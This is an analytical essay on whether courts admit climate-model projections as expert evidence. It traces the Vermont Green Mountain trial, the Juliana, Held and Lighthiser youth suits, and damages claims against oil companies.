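Hansen concluded that a large rise in sea level was virtually certain if emissions kept increasing. In a 2005 essay he had estimated that two to three degrees of warming would probably raise the sea by at least six metres within a century, about ten times the top of the IPCC's range of 18 to 59 centimetres. In court he acknowledged that no model could predict how far the break-up of ice sheets would raise the sea, or when.

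### The objections and the answers

The carmakers argued that nobody had tested Hansen's theory or could test it, and that it had no known error rate. Sessions agreed that the error rate was unknown and that no laboratory could run the test. He reasoned that only the disaster itself would settle the matter, and that it would be "ridiculous" to exclude the testimony because the disaster had not yet happened. He thought error rates suited things like medical screening tests, which give many results that doctors can check, but that a prediction about the whole planet had to be judged by how well it fitted past climates and model results. That reasoning explains why the usual tests were unavailable, but it does not make the opinion reliable, so the ruling depends on the quality of Hansen's other evidence.

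The judge also thought it reasonable for an expert to rely on climate history, since no model could simulate the break-up of an ice sheet. He accepted that history was an imperfect guide, because the present forcing has no precedent.

Under *Joiner*, Sessions also had to consider how far Hansen had gone beyond his data. He wrote that trained experts commonly extrapolate from existing data and that he saw no excessive gap between Hansen's data and his conclusion, but he gave little explanation. The ice that melted in Meltwater Pulse 1A lay at a lower latitude than Greenland or Antarctica, so it is a doubtful guide to how their ice will behave, but the forcing at that time was also much smaller than today's. Hansen's comparison works only if today's larger forcing makes up for the colder location. Sessions noted both differences in a footnote without weighing one against the other, and a stricter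 judge could reasonably have excluded the six-metre estimate on this ground.

Hansen's 2005 essay had not been peer-reviewed, and a peer-reviewed paper on his sea-level theory came out on 7 May 2007, four days after he testified. The judge conceded that the work was "not extensively peer-reviewed", but gave more weight to the fact that Hansen had presented his views to other scientists for years and had not developed them for the trial.

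To show that other scientists took the theory seriously, Vermont's side produced a peer-reviewed article by a group that included Richard Alley, a leading glaciologist. The group concluded that current knowledge could not rule out a return to conditions in which ice-sheet loss had raised sea level by metres. It also warned that the world could cross a threshold for many metres of rise well before 2100. Both conclusions are weaker than Hansen's claim, because failing to rule out an outcome does not make it virtually certain, and the sea could take centuries to rise after the world crosses the threshold. The article shows that Hansen's concern was scientifically respectable, which may be all that admissibility requires, but it does not support his timetable.

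The carmakers also pointed out that Hansen's figures were far above the IPCC's. The judge called the comparison misleading, because the IPCC's range left out the disintegration Hansen predicted. He was right that the range could not refute Hansen, but it also gave him no support. The later consensus that a metre or more was possible was closer to Hansen's view but still well below six metres.

### Christy's rebuttal

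To rebut Hansen, the carmakers called John Christy, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Alabama in Huntsville and the state's official climatologist. They turned to him late in the case, after their first choice, Patrick Michaels, declined to testify. Christy said the evidence did not support rapid sea level rise. He accepted the GRACE data as accurate but noted that they covered only a few years. He also cited data suggesting that a warmer climate would bring more snow to the ice sheets and make them grow.

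The judge treated the short GRACE satellite record as a reason to give the data less weight, since Hansen also relied on other sources. On snowfall, he thought most scientists disagreed with Christy, and he quoted Alley's testimony to Congress that melting was widespread even where more snow was falling.

Christy's concessions helped Vermont. He agreed that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the past fifty years, that burning fossil fuels was the main cause of rising carbon dioxide, and that the climate could respond out of proportion to a forcing. The two sides' experts therefore agreed on much of the underlying science and disagreed mainly about the ice.

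Christy's most damaging point was his estimate that if the whole country adopted the rules, the world would be about 0.01°C cooler in 2100. Hansen did not contradict him. Chief Justice Roberts had made much the same objection a few weeks earlier in his dissent in the Massachusetts case. The judge replied that Hansen had never claimed the rules would prevent a tipping point by themselves. Hansen had described an "alternative scenario", in which countries cut emissions across many industries and keep further warming to about 0.8°C, and had said that Vermont's rules were consistent with it.

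This answer was enough because the testimony served a limited purpose. Vermont did not have to prove that its rules would save any coastline. The main legal question was whether federal law overrode them, and Sessions valued Hansen's evidence as context for the carmakers' claim that the rules were useless. His findings summarised Hansen's predictions, but he did not find that the sea would rise by any particular amount. His own statement was more modest, that scientists widely accept that human emissions are warming the planet and that the consequences are likely to be harmful.

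### Maple trees and ski slopes

The carmakers also tried to exclude Rock, a professor at the University of New Hampshire and the lead author of a federal assessment of climate change in New England. Rock had used two global models. The one from Britain's Hadley Centre projected regional warming of 6°F (about 3.3°C) by 2100, and the one from Canada projected 10°F (about 5.6°C). He said that under either projection New England would eventually lose its maple trees. He also said that autumn colours would fade, skiing would suffer and maple syrup production, which depends on freezing nights followed by mild days, would decline.

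Rock's evidence had obvious weaknesses. The assessment had downscaled both global models to New England, but the models did not account for local influences such as elevation and the direction the coast faces. Rock agreed that they were not ideal and that the region needed its own models. He had not built the global models and lacked the expertise to evaluate them fully. His evidence on skiing came from a study of New Hampshire, and his data on the first frost came from a single city.

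Sessions admitted all of the testimony. The federal government had chosen the two models for its national assessment. A later study by Katharine Hayhoe and colleagues, which used nine models and a better method of downscaling, had produced nearly the same temperatures. That agreement is useful evidence, although models can share errors, and neither study's figures for 2100 could be checked against observations. Christy called climate models "scientifically crude at best", but Sessions noted that Christy had used the combined results of several models in his own report for the case.

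In a footnote, the judge also explained that he gave weight to Rock's evidence about what warming would do to Vermont, the subject Rock knew best, and not to any exact figure for the warming. Rock, a botanist, assumed the warming that the models projected and explained what would follow from it. The judge therefore did not have to choose between 6°F and 10°F, but a court putting a dollar value on the lost maples would have had to.

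The third expert the carmakers challenged, K.G. Duleep, used a model whose error rate was easy to test. He estimated how much fuel a car would save if its maker added various technologies. To check his method, he took the data for an older car, added the technologies found in a newer one and compared the result with the newer car's measured fuel economy. He had made such comparisons for every size of vehicle he modelled. In an earlier study, his results had also come within 4% of those from a rival model that the carmakers' own expert used. Nobody could check Hansen's prediction in this way, because the outcome lay decades ahead.

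### How past projections have done

Nobody can yet check a prediction about ice in 2100, but projections of global temperature go back far enough to compare with what happened. In a 2020 paper, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues reviewed models from the 1970s to the late 2000s and found them "generally quite accurate in predicting global warming". Brose (2023) discusses their paper in *Admitting Evidence of Climate Change Under Daubert*.

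Brose also cites an 82% accuracy rate from the review. Lawyers should be careful with that figure because it depends on how close a projection had to come to count as accurate, which Brose does not explain. The projections also share much of their physics and cover overlapping years, so unlike 100 blood samples, they are not separate trials. An 82% success rate for past temperature projections does not mean that a new projection has an 82% chance of being right, least of all one about rainfall or ice.

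Critics cite a much worse figure, an error rate of 97%, because 111 of 114 models showed more warming between 1998 and 2012 than observers measured. Brose replies that natural variability slowed the warming in those years, and that a model that shows too much warming has not failed if the observed figure is still within its range of uncertainty.

The two sides define error differently. Suppose a model projects 0.2°C of warming in a decade, give or take 0.15°C, and the world warms by 0.1°C. The critics would count that as a miss, although it is within the stated range. Their count is still somewhat informative, because it puts the observed warming near the bottom 3% of the ensemble. That would be surprising for a period chosen at random, but much less so for one chosen because warming had slowed.

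Some models in the latest international ensemble have a more serious fault. They are so sensitive to carbon dioxide that they reproduce past temperatures and ancient climates poorly. Hausfather and four other scientists warned about this "hot model" problem in *Nature* in 2022. A 2020 review, which four of the five had helped to write, found that climate sensitivity was very likely between 2.3 and 4.7°C. By the formula from the worked example above, a model with a sensitivity of 5.5°C would give 3.2°C of eventual warming at 420 ppm, compared with 1.75°C for a sensitivity of 3°C.

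Experts in court often cite the average of an ensemble of climate models, and a few models that project too much warming can raise that average. An opposing lawyer should ask which models the expert included and why. Hindcasting, which compares a model's output with the past climate, allowed scientists to identify the faulty models long before anyone could check their projections for 2100, and this counts in favor of the method.

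### The case for keeping projections out

*An Inconvenient Burden of Proof* (2011), by the energy lawyer Harlow and the climate scientist Spencer, argued that federal courts should exclude the plaintiffs' expert evidence in suits for money against companies that emit carbon dioxide. Harlow and Spencer thought *Daubert* would require plaintiffs to show that carbon dioxide had materially changed the climate and that this change had caused their particular losses. In their view, scientific consensus was not enough to show either, because *Daubert* requires theories that scientists have tested. They acknowledged that suits seeking only a court order, and cases in states with other rules, might fare better.

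It is now much easier for an expert to show that humans influence the climate. According to Brose, the IPCC's 2021 report called this influence an established fact. It is still hard to link a global change to its effects on one plaintiff's property.

Harlow and Spencer also argued that climate projections can have no known error rate because global warming is a one-of-a-kind event. This is a good argument against Hansen's estimate for the ice sheets, since nobody has watched an ice sheet disintegrate under present conditions, but a poor one against projections of global temperature, which scientists have been publishing and checking for decades.

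They added that twenty years of work had not narrowed the range of projected warming. Brose concedes this but says scientists have become more confident in the range. A wide range is a reason to distrust an expert who offers a single number, but not one who reports the whole range.

Other critics whom Brose answers object that climate models contain too many assumptions and give modellers too much freedom in making them. They call calibration adjustments "fudge factors" that let modellers reach a preferred result. The danger is real, but the objection would also exclude many models that courts already use. In the Vermont trial, John Heywood, an engineering professor at MIT, stated that most models in his field contain parts that depend on the modeller's judgement and can't be traced to a source. He thought the usual remedy was to compare the results with measurements from real cars.

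The critics' best argument concerns local projections, which plaintiffs usually need because they sue over a particular town or farm. The IPCC wrote in its fifth assessment that work on downscaling, which derives local projections from global models, was weakly coordinated and that downscaled reconstructions of the current climate could contain significant errors. Engel and Overpeck warn that for many places there may be few published studies or none. They suggest that the judge ask what other downscaling methods exist and how the expert's choice compares.

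### The case for letting them in

Engel and Overpeck consider *Daubert* an awkward fit for climate science, because its reference to error rates assumes experiments repeated under controlled conditions. They do not think this makes climate projections unscientific. The philosopher Karl Popper, whom the Supreme Court cited in *Daubert*, held that it must be possible to prove a scientific claim false, but did not require that anyone be able to run the test in practice. Climate scientists test their claims against several kinds of evidence at once, such as observations, ancient climates and models.

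They offer judges three principles. First, a judge should give more weight to findings that represent a consensus of qualified climate scientists, starting with reports such as the IPCC's but moving to newer peer-reviewed work when the science has advanced. Second, a judge should weigh a model by how well it reproduces present and past conditions, especially for the variable at issue. Third, the expert should have trained and published in the relevant part of climate science.

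The second principle is the most useful because it stops a party from using one success to support a different claim. A model's match with a century of global temperatures does not show that it can predict rainfall in one valley. Hansen would do well on training under these principles, and less well on consensus. He had no model of collapsing ice to compare with the past. But Engel and Overpeck would apply the same test to other methods, so a judge could have asked how well his reasoning explained earlier collapses.

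One objection to the first principle is that it settles science by majority vote. Engel and Overpeck reply that publication in good journals is a fair measure unless someone shows that dissenters face a barrier to publishing. This measure is sensible for judges who cannot evaluate the physics themselves, but it helps less when a risk is new and little has been published on it, as was the case for ice sheets in 2007.

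Brose concedes that forward-looking climate models would probably fail a strict reading of *Daubert*, mainly because nobody can fully test them in advance. He would instead have judges treat climate modellers as "hyperqualified technicians" under *Kumho Tire* and compare them with other technical experts who routinely testify, such as fingerprint and firearms examiners.

Judges admit firearms and fingerprint examiners on weak evidence. The best study of matching cartridge cases to guns found about one false match in 66, but it was nearly the only proper study. When the FBI sent a defendant's fingerprints to state laboratories in one case, 9 of the 39 laboratories failed to identify both prints. Examiners also disagree on how many points of a fingerprint must match. Britain has used sixteen and Australia twelve. Climate modellers have longer training, shared data and tougher peer review, so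 Brose argues that a judge who admits the examiners should readily admit the modellers.

The comparison exposes a double standard, but it doesn't show that climate projections are reliable. A judge who found it persuasive could respond by excluding fingerprint evidence instead of admitting the projections. Researchers can also measure a firearms examiner's error rate by testing the examiner on cartridge cases from known guns, but nobody can yet check projections for 2100. Brose partly fills this gap with the IPCC's 90% likelihoods, but those are probabilities that scientists assign to their findings, not measurements of how often such findings turn out to be wrong.

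Relabelling scientists as technicians may also be unnecessary. Under *Kumho Tire*, judges apply the *Daubert* factors flexibly to every kind of expert, so technical experts do not face an easier test. Sessions relied on that flexibility to admit Hansen as a scientist.

### Few rulings, and none of these before a jury

Few courts besides the one in Vermont have ruled on whether to admit climate projections. Brose found that American courts had dismissed most climate suits on threshold questions such as standing, and that few suits had reached trial. Even at trial, the other side may not challenge the projections. In *Held v. Montana*, a suit by young people that went to trial in 2023, the state did not try to exclude the evidence from climate models. *Green Mountain*, the Vermont decision, came from a trial court, so no other judge has to follow it.

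It was also a bench trial, which Sessions said made a liberal approach to expert evidence particularly appropriate. Jurors may be overawed by an expert, while a judge is used to finding the weak points in such testimony. He also ruled on the motion in the same opinion that decided the case, after hearing Hansen, Christy and the cross-examination. If he doubted the six-metre figure, he could give it little weight.

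In a jury trial, the judge would normally have to decide whether to admit expert testimony before the jurors heard it. If one side challenges the expert, the judge may hold a hearing that Engel and Overpeck describe as a trial within a trial, in which each side calls witnesses on whether the expert is reliable. Excluding the testimony can end the case if the plaintiff has no other evidence of causation. But if the judge admits a prediction that cities will be submerged, jurors may remember that outcome and forget how uncertain it is.

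Suits for money are the most likely to have a jury, and they also need more from a projection. In Vermont the evidence was background, and the result did not depend on how far or how fast the sea would rise. The result of a suit over the cost of a sea wall could depend on both, because they affect how high the wall must be. Under the amended Rule 702, the judge must first find that the expert probably has enough data for the opinion, which makes it harder to leave questions about a short satellite record or a study from the neighbouring state entirely to the jury.

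A judge in such a case could admit part of Hansen's evidence and exclude the rest. The jury could hear that ice sheets have collapsed quickly before, and that scientists cannot rule out another collapse, without hearing an estimate of six metres of sea level rise within a century.

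## Climate evidence at trial in suits by young people

Lawyers have rarely cross-examined climate scientists in American courts. In the Sabin Center's *The Role of Attribution Science in Climate Litigation*, Michael Gerrard, a law professor at Columbia, counts three occasions. The first was the Vermont trial in 2007, and the other two were in suits by young people, *Held v. Montana* in 2023 and *Lighthiser v. Trump* in 2025. An earlier suit by young people, *Juliana v. United States*, produced the best-known ruling in such a case but never reached trial.

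Our Children's Trust, a nonprofit law firm in Oregon, brought all three suits. The plaintiffs argued that governments were violating their constitutional rights by promoting fossil fuels. Because the plaintiffs were young, much of the harm they described lay in the future.

### The expert reports in *Juliana*

Twenty-one young people and an environmental group sued the federal government in 2015, joined by James Hansen, Vermont's main witness, as guardian for future generations. The plaintiffs claimed a right to a "climate system capable of sustaining human life". They wanted a judge to order the government to make a plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions and draw down the excess carbon dioxide in the air.

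The government asked for summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial if there is no real dispute about the facts. The trial judge mostly refused, and the government appealed. The three Ninth Circuit judges who decided *Juliana v. United States* (2020) therefore had the experts' written reports but no trial testimony from them.

Judge Hurwitz, writing for himself and one colleague, cited projections from these reports that by 2100 the world might warm by more than 6°C and the sea might rise by 15 to 30 feet (about 4.6 to 9.1 metres). Six degrees is well above the best estimate for even the highest-emissions scenario in the IPCC's 2021 report. The sea-level range is close to the estimate of six metres or more that Hansen had defended in Vermont.

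Hurwitz called the plaintiffs' evidence compelling but did not find that either projection was correct. On an appeal about summary judgment, judges must read the evidence in the way most favourable to the side that wants a trial, here the plaintiffs. He noted that the government "by and large" had not disputed the factual basis of the claims.

Some supporters overstated the ruling. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre used the headline *Ninth Circuit Concludes US Government and Fossil Fuels Responsible for Grave Harms*. The majority held only that there was "at least a genuine factual dispute", which a trial would have had to settle, about whether federal policies were a substantial factor in the plaintiffs' injuries.

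### Why the courts could not supply the remedy

The plaintiffs met the first two parts of the standing test, injury and causation. One had left her home on the Navajo Reservation because water was scarce, and another had fled floods at his coastal home several times. The majority accepted these as concrete injuries that climate change would continue to cause. Causation was easier to show than in *Bellon*, the case about five refineries, because the plaintiffs were suing over fifty years of national policy and the United States had produced over 25% of the world's emissions between 1850 and 2012.

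The plaintiffs failed on redressability. The majority asked whether the order they sought would probably relieve their injuries and whether a federal court had the power to issue it.

On the first question, the plaintiffs' own experts weakened the case. They said the concentration of carbon dioxide had to fall to 350 ppm to stabilise the climate, when it was already above 410. None claimed that ending federal leases and subsidies would achieve this, or would even stop the concentration from rising. One called for nearly complete decarbonisation and decades of new infrastructure, and another listed measures ranging from efficient light bulbs to hydrogen-powered aircraft. Hurwitz was sceptical that the order would help enough, but he assumed it would and turned to whether the court had the power to issue it.

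Here the majority ruled against the plaintiffs. It reasoned that any effective plan would involve choices, such as how much to spend on public transport and how fast to change the energy supply, that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the President. The plaintiffs replied that the government could write the plan itself. Hurwitz answered that a judge would still have to decide whether the plan was good enough and then supervise it for decades. The majority also held that merely declaring that the government was violating the Constitution would not be enough, because a declaration might comfort the plaintiffs but would not reduce their injuries.

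A severe projection helped the plaintiffs show injury, but it also implied that preventing the harm would take a larger programme, which a judge was less able to order. A court would have had the power to grant a modest request, such as cancelling one group of coal leases, but doing so would have made almost no difference to the climate.

Hayes and Peltz (2020), in *Silver Linings in the 9th Circuit’s Juliana Decision*, found some comfort in the court's reliance on redressability rather than the political question doctrine, under which courts refuse to decide matters that belong to the other branches of government. Hayes and Peltz thought a ruling based on that doctrine would have barred all constitutional climate claims in the Ninth Circuit, whereas the redressability ruling left room for a suit seeking a different remedy. The plaintiffs later went to the Supreme Court but never got a trial.

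### Judge Staton and the point of no return

Judge Staton dissented. She agreed that no single case could stop climate change, but she defined the injury differently, as a violation of the plaintiffs' right to be free from irreversible and catastrophic climate change. She reasoned that most of that injury would come only once warming passed a point of no return, so a court order that merely delayed reaching that point would give meaningful relief.

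An example with invented numbers shows the disagreement. Suppose the point of no return is 450 ppm, and the concentration is 410 ppm and rising by 2.5 ppm a year. The world will reach the threshold in 16 years. If a court order slows the rise by 4%, the world will reach it about eight months later. Staton would count that delay as relief because governments could use the time to do more, but the majority held that delay was not enough.

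Her argument is strongest if the threshold is close and other countries are also cutting emissions, because a small extra cut might then decide whether the world crosses it. If emissions will take the world far past the threshold, the same cut would only briefly delay the crossing. The court would therefore need to know roughly where the threshold is, which is among the things climate scientists know least precisely.

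Staton thought the plaintiffs' figure of 350 ppm gave judges a clear line. But atmospheric carbon dioxide passed 350 ppm in the late 1980s, so the figure can be a target to return to but not a point of no return that still lies ahead. At this stage, she only had to decide that the plaintiffs had enough evidence to try to prove a threshold at trial, not what the threshold was.

She also wrote that, on current trends, government scientists expected the sea to rise more than eight feet (about 2.5 metres) by 2100. Her source was a 2017 report from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration that set out six scenarios, from 0.3 to 2.5 metres. She quoted the highest, which the report labels "extreme", as though it were what the scientists expected. A government expert could have pointed this out at a trial.

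On the law, Staton argued that *Massachusetts v. EPA* had already settled the matter, because the Supreme Court had held that slowing the growth of emissions was relief enough. The majority replied that Massachusetts, unlike these plaintiffs, was a state and had a procedural right. Staton answered that a procedural right only excuses a plaintiff from proving that the agency will change its decision. The Court had still needed to decide whether lower emissions would help, and it had found that they would. Her reading of the 2007 opinion is fair, although the Court never said how much weaker its reasoning would be without the state's special position.

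The majority also objected that if the danger was the destruction of the country, every citizen would suffer it equally, whereas standing requires an injury particular to the plaintiff. That objection would apply to any projected catastrophe, but not to a suit over the flooding of a plaintiff's own house. A writer at The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, found Staton's dissent "unmoored and lacking" as a legal opinion, though many readers would find it inspiring.

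### How *Held* shrank before trial

Sixteen Montanans aged two to eighteen sued their state in March 2020 over its energy policy, which favoured fossil fuels, and a provision of the Montana Environmental Policy Act (MEPA). The act requires state agencies to study the environmental effects of projects such as coal mines before approving them. The provision, known as the MEPA limitation, stopped agencies from considering greenhouse gas emissions and climate change in those studies.

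The plaintiffs also asked the court to order and supervise a plan to cut the state's emissions. In August 2021 Judge Seeley dismissed that request as beyond her authority, for much the same reason the Ninth Circuit gave in *Juliana*. She let the case continue because Montana law allowed her to declare a statute unconstitutional without ordering anything more. In March 2023 the state repealed the energy policy, and she dismissed the claims that depended on it. When the trial began in June 2023, the main question left was whether the MEPA limitation violated the state constitution.

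### What the judge found about the future

Montana First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order* (2023) contains Seeley's account of the evidence. Cathy Whitlock, the lead author of a 2017 assessment of Montana's climate, supplied most of the local projections that she adopted:

| Projection for Montana | By mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra days a year above 90°F (32°C) | 11 to 30 | as much as two months |
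| Warming since 1971–2000, intermediate emissions | – | 5.6°F (3.1°C) |
| Warming since 1971–2000, high emissions | – | 9.8°F (5.4°C) |

Seeley also found that children born in 2020 will live through two to seven times as many extreme events, especially heatwaves, as people born in 1960. Snowpack will keep shrinking, and wildfires will get significantly worse unless emissions fall soon. Glacier National Park had about 146 glaciers in 1850, but only 26 larger than 25 acres remained in 2015. Models project that the park will lose its glaciers if emissions keep rising.

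The two warming figures differ by 4.2°F, and Seeley did not choose between them. She did not need to know exactly how warm Montana will become to decide whether agencies may ignore climate change. Her figures for hot days are harder to use because the finding omits the emissions scenario they are based on.

She was also more definite about rain and snow than the science easily supports. She wrote that Montana will get more precipitation in spring and autumn and less in winter and summer. She gave no likelihood, although models disagree about precipitation in the western United States. The finding that late-summer droughts will get worse has firmer support, because heat dries the soil even if precipitation increases slightly.

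### The expert who did not testify

Montana had one climate scientist on its witness list, Judith Curry, who runs a weather and climate forecasting company. In her written report she argued that the extremes the plaintiffs had experienced were within the range of natural variability, that worse ones had occurred in the early twentieth century, and that the plaintiffs greatly exaggerated the danger ahead.

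Before the trial the plaintiffs asked Seeley to exclude or limit Curry's testimony. Our Children's Trust's *Plaintiffs' Motion in Limine No. 5* listed nine areas in which they said she had no expertise, including energy engineering, economics, children's health and Montana's own climate. The last was the most serious, because Curry had said in her deposition that she had never researched or published on Montana's climate and had first reviewed the scientific literature on it for this case. She had spent 50 hours on her report, and an assistant had spent 70. The motion also cited a defamation case in Washington, D.C., in which a judge had excluded her evidence because she had summarised other experts' conclusions and presented them as her own.

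Montana's rule on expert evidence leaves more to the factfinder than the federal rule does. In Montana, the judge decides whether the field is reliable and the expert is qualified, but the factfinder decides whether the expert applied the field's methods reliably. Under the amended federal Rule 702, the judge must be satisfied that the expert applied them reliably before admitting the testimony. Seeley granted the plaintiffs' motion only in part, so Curry could still have testified on some subjects.

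The State never called Curry to testify. In *Held v Montana Climate Lawsuit*, she writes that she told the State's lead lawyer several times that the cross-examination of the plaintiffs' scientists was going badly. One lawyer, she says, kept saying "ICP" for IPCC and "RPC" for RCP, the prefix for a set of emissions scenarios. After she sent in a script and slides for her testimony, the lead lawyer phoned to say that the State was letting her "off the hook".

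The attorney general's office said it did not call Curry because it did not want to waste public money on unnecessary testimony. Julia Olson, who leads Our Children's Trust, said Curry's evidence clearly would not have stood up. Each had a reason to prefer their own explanation, and each explanation could be partly true. The explanations don't show whether Curry's report was right, because nobody tested it at trial.

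### Her criticisms of the plaintiffs' science

Curry's first complaint was that the plaintiffs' experts relied heavily on RCP8.5, a very-high-emissions scenario that she considers implausible. She has a point, since modellers have retired the highest scenario in the set that replaced the RCPs. However, Seeley also recorded projected warming of 5.6°F under an intermediate scenario, which is still a large change.

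She also objected that the plaintiffs' climate experts were ecologists without expertise in what causes extreme weather. This was true of some of them. Steven Running was a professor of global ecology and Jack Stanford studied freshwater life, but Whitlock was a professor of earth sciences who had led the state's climate assessment. A judge who strictly applied Engel and Overpeck's test of an expert's training and publications would have been cautious about both an ecologist's opinion on the cause of a particular flood and Curry's opinion on Montana.

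Her best criticism was that the experts attributed any recent extreme event to emissions merely because emissions have warmed Montana. Seeley's findings about Rikki Held, whose family owns a ranch, are open to this objection. They list a 2012 fire that cut off the ranch's electricity for a month and a 2017 flood that eroded its riverbank among the climate-related harms, but do not estimate how much more likely emissions had made either event.

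### How much warming Montana causes

The State's lawyers did press one scientific question, asking nearly all of the plaintiffs' experts how much warming Montana's emissions caused. According to Curry, none gave a figure. The experts answered that every ton counts.

Curry worked out a figure herself. She put Montana's share of global carbon dioxide emissions at 0.09%. If the world warms by 2°C, then

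0.0009 × 2°C = 0.0018°C

Her estimate leaves out coal, oil and gas extracted in Montana but burned elsewhere, for which the plaintiffs also blamed the State. But even if this fuel made Montana's share ten times as large, the result would be below 0.02°C. In federal court, a number this small could have ended the case, as the refineries' small share did in *Bellon*.

Seeley accepted the experts' answer and found that each ton of emissions adds to warming and so to the plaintiffs' exposure to harm. This is correct physics, but she didn't quantify that addition. She also wrote that "unrefuted testimony" had established that the State's disregard of climate change was harming the plaintiffs. No other scientist had contradicted the plaintiffs' climate scientists because only the plaintiffs had called any, but the State had contested the size of Montana's contribution in cross-examination and in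 its closing argument.

### Why Montana's constitution made the difference

In August 2023 Seeley ruled that the MEPA limitation was unconstitutional and barred the State from applying it. The Montana Supreme Court upheld her decision in December 2024.

The federal Constitution doesn't mention the environment, and the judges in *Juliana* had to assume that the right the plaintiffs claimed existed. Montana's constitution guarantees a clean and healthful environment and requires the state to maintain and improve it for present and future generations. In a 1999 case about water containing arsenic, the state's supreme court held that these protections are preventive, so people can sue before the damage occurs. Under a right of this kind, a projection is evidence of the harm the state must prevent, whereas a federal plaintiff needs it to show an imminent injury.

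State courts also don't have to follow Article III, which has stopped many federal climate suits. They have their own rules on who may sue, and Seeley could treat a declaration as a remedy in itself.

The constitutional right alone would not have been enough, though. Despite that right, Seeley had refused to order a plan to cut emissions. The plaintiffs won because they could also challenge a specific statute that required agencies to ignore the harm, and striking down statutes is a normal part of a court's job.

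The State still contested redressability, arguing that the court had no way to help the plaintiffs. It cited a law that the governor had signed three weeks before the trial. In most cases, the law barred courts from voiding or delaying a permit because an agency had failed to study the permit's effect on the climate. Seeley struck down that law as well.

The victory was narrow. The State can no longer bar agencies from considering emissions when they review a coal mine or a power plant, but the agencies may still approve the project. The State had argued that the order would not restrict its power to permit new fossil fuel plants. Whether the decision lowers Montana's emissions therefore depends on how the agencies use that information.

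### The return to federal court in *Lighthiser*

In 2025 young plaintiffs went back to federal court, this time in Montana, to challenge President Trump's executive orders promoting fossil fuels. Climate scientists testified at a hearing that September. Gerrard reports that the court accepted the science but dismissed the suit purely on legal grounds, and that the Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in 2026.

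A federal judge in Montana has to follow the Ninth Circuit's decisions, so *Juliana* was an obstacle from the start. Live witnesses could strengthen the evidence of harm, but *Juliana* had not failed for lack of it. Two courts in Montana had accepted much the same science, but young plaintiffs had won in only one of them.

### Whether the courts "validated" climate models

Courts have been willing to believe climate science. The Sabin Center has counted 49 American decisions that cite the IPCC, and Gerrard knows of no court anywhere that has seriously questioned the basic findings. Advocates sometimes say that rulings in young people's suits have validated the science or the models behind it, but a judge's statements about a model are only as strong as the test the model went through in that case.

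In *Juliana* the appeals judges assumed the plaintiffs' evidence was true in order to decide whether there should be a trial. In *Lighthiser* the court heard witnesses but dismissed the suit on legal grounds, so the result did not depend on the science. Later judges are free to ignore what the court wrote about the science.

Only *Held* produced post-trial findings of fact that supported the result. Seeley wrote little about models in those findings. She found that they are an important tool for predicting climate change and that scientists reasonably rely on them, citing about a dozen lines of Running's testimony. Her reasoning resembles the old test of general acceptance. Her seven findings on projections include no hindcast, error rate or comparison between models, because nobody had made her consider them.

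The State denied nearly every allegation in its formal answer to the complaint, and it objected to some of the plaintiffs' exhibits. The Montana First Judicial District Court's *Minute Order Day 5* (2023) records that Seeley admitted four exhibits over objections that day and refused one. She later cited one of the four for the IPCC's findings on mental health. But by the end of the trial she had admitted 168 exhibits from the plaintiffs and four from the State, and had heard 24 witnesses for the plaintiffs and three for the State. None of the State's witnesses was a climate scientist.

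In the Vermont trial, by contrast, Judge Sessions had to weigh Hansen's evidence against Christy's. Sessions's findings about the future were weaker than Seeley's, but they are better evidence that the science can withstand a challenge in court.

Montana did not call a scientist to testify, which is still some evidence that the projections contained no obvious error. The State had a strong motive to attack them and plenty of notice, since the two sides had exchanged 22 expert reports and taken 36 depositions. If there had been an obvious error, the State would probably have shown it to the judge. Curry's account weakens this inference, because lawyers who could not follow the science might have missed even a serious error.

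### Why governments argue about law instead

A defendant who wins on standing can end the case before trial, as the federal government did in *Juliana*. The defendant then avoids the expense of experts and a week of press coverage of testimony from sympathetic young plaintiffs. The ruling also helps the defendant in the next case, whereas discrediting one plaintiff's rainfall model would not stop another plaintiff from bringing a better one.

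Contesting the science is also risky for defendants, because their experts would face cross-examination and their own documents may support the plaintiffs. The federal government would have had to explain a 1983 EPA report that projected 2°C of warming by 2040 and warned against waiting to act. Oil companies have a similar problem, and Gerrard notes that even they accept the IPCC's findings when they defend suits over climate damage.

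A defendant's most useful scientific argument is that its own emissions cause very little warming, which it can make without disputing climate science. A lawyer can use the same physics as the plaintiffs, and simple multiplication, to argue that Montana's emissions cause less than a hundredth of a degree of warming. The argument suits a legal defence because causation and redressability both depend on how much difference the defendant makes.

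Curry, too, concluded that the State was right to treat the case as a narrow procedural matter and avoid a "3-ring climate circus", although she thought she could have "shredded" the plaintiffs' experts.

The strategy works only if the legal defence succeeds. Montana's failed, leaving the State with hundreds of findings based mostly on the plaintiffs' evidence. Appeals courts normally accept a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, and a party cannot call new witnesses on appeal.

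## Projected damage in suits for money

States, cities and counties have mostly sued oil companies, seeking money, whereas the young plaintiffs in *Juliana* and *Held* wanted judges to change government policy. Nearly 40 suits against the industry were pending in July 2026, according to Grist's *As climate lawsuits advance, the oil industry enters 'panic mode'*. At least five had reached discovery, the stage at which each side can demand evidence from the other.

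A jury deciding what Chevron owes a city would need a figure for the harm. The young plaintiffs in *Held* did not have to prove one, so Judge Seeley could accept that every ton of emissions adds to the harm without calculating how much.

### Past losses and future costs

The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor Energy in 2018 to recover part of what they spend coping with heatwaves, wildfires and floods. Theirs is one of dozens of suits that seek money for both past and future harm, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*.

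A city suing to recover its repair bills after a flood needs evidence of attribution. If it sues for the cost of a sea wall it has not yet built, it also needs a projection of future harm, which requires choosing an emissions scenario.

Most of the money a plaintiff seeks can be for future harm. Multnomah County, which includes Portland, Oregon, sued oil companies and others over the "heat dome" of June 2021, a spell of extreme heat that killed 69 people there. In its 2023 complaint, *County of Multnomah v. Exxon Mobil Corp*, the county asked for about $50 million for past damage, which is about a thousandth of the total, along with $1.5 billion for future damage and $50 billion for a fund to prepare for extreme heat.

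Future costs are hard to assign, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a city expects the sea to rise 60 centimetres and plans a $200 million wall, and one company has caused 2.4% of global warming. If a court divided the cost in proportion, the company would owe $4.8 million. But if the court asked what would have happened without the company, it might award nothing, because the sea would rise only about 1.4 centimetres less and the city would build the same wall.

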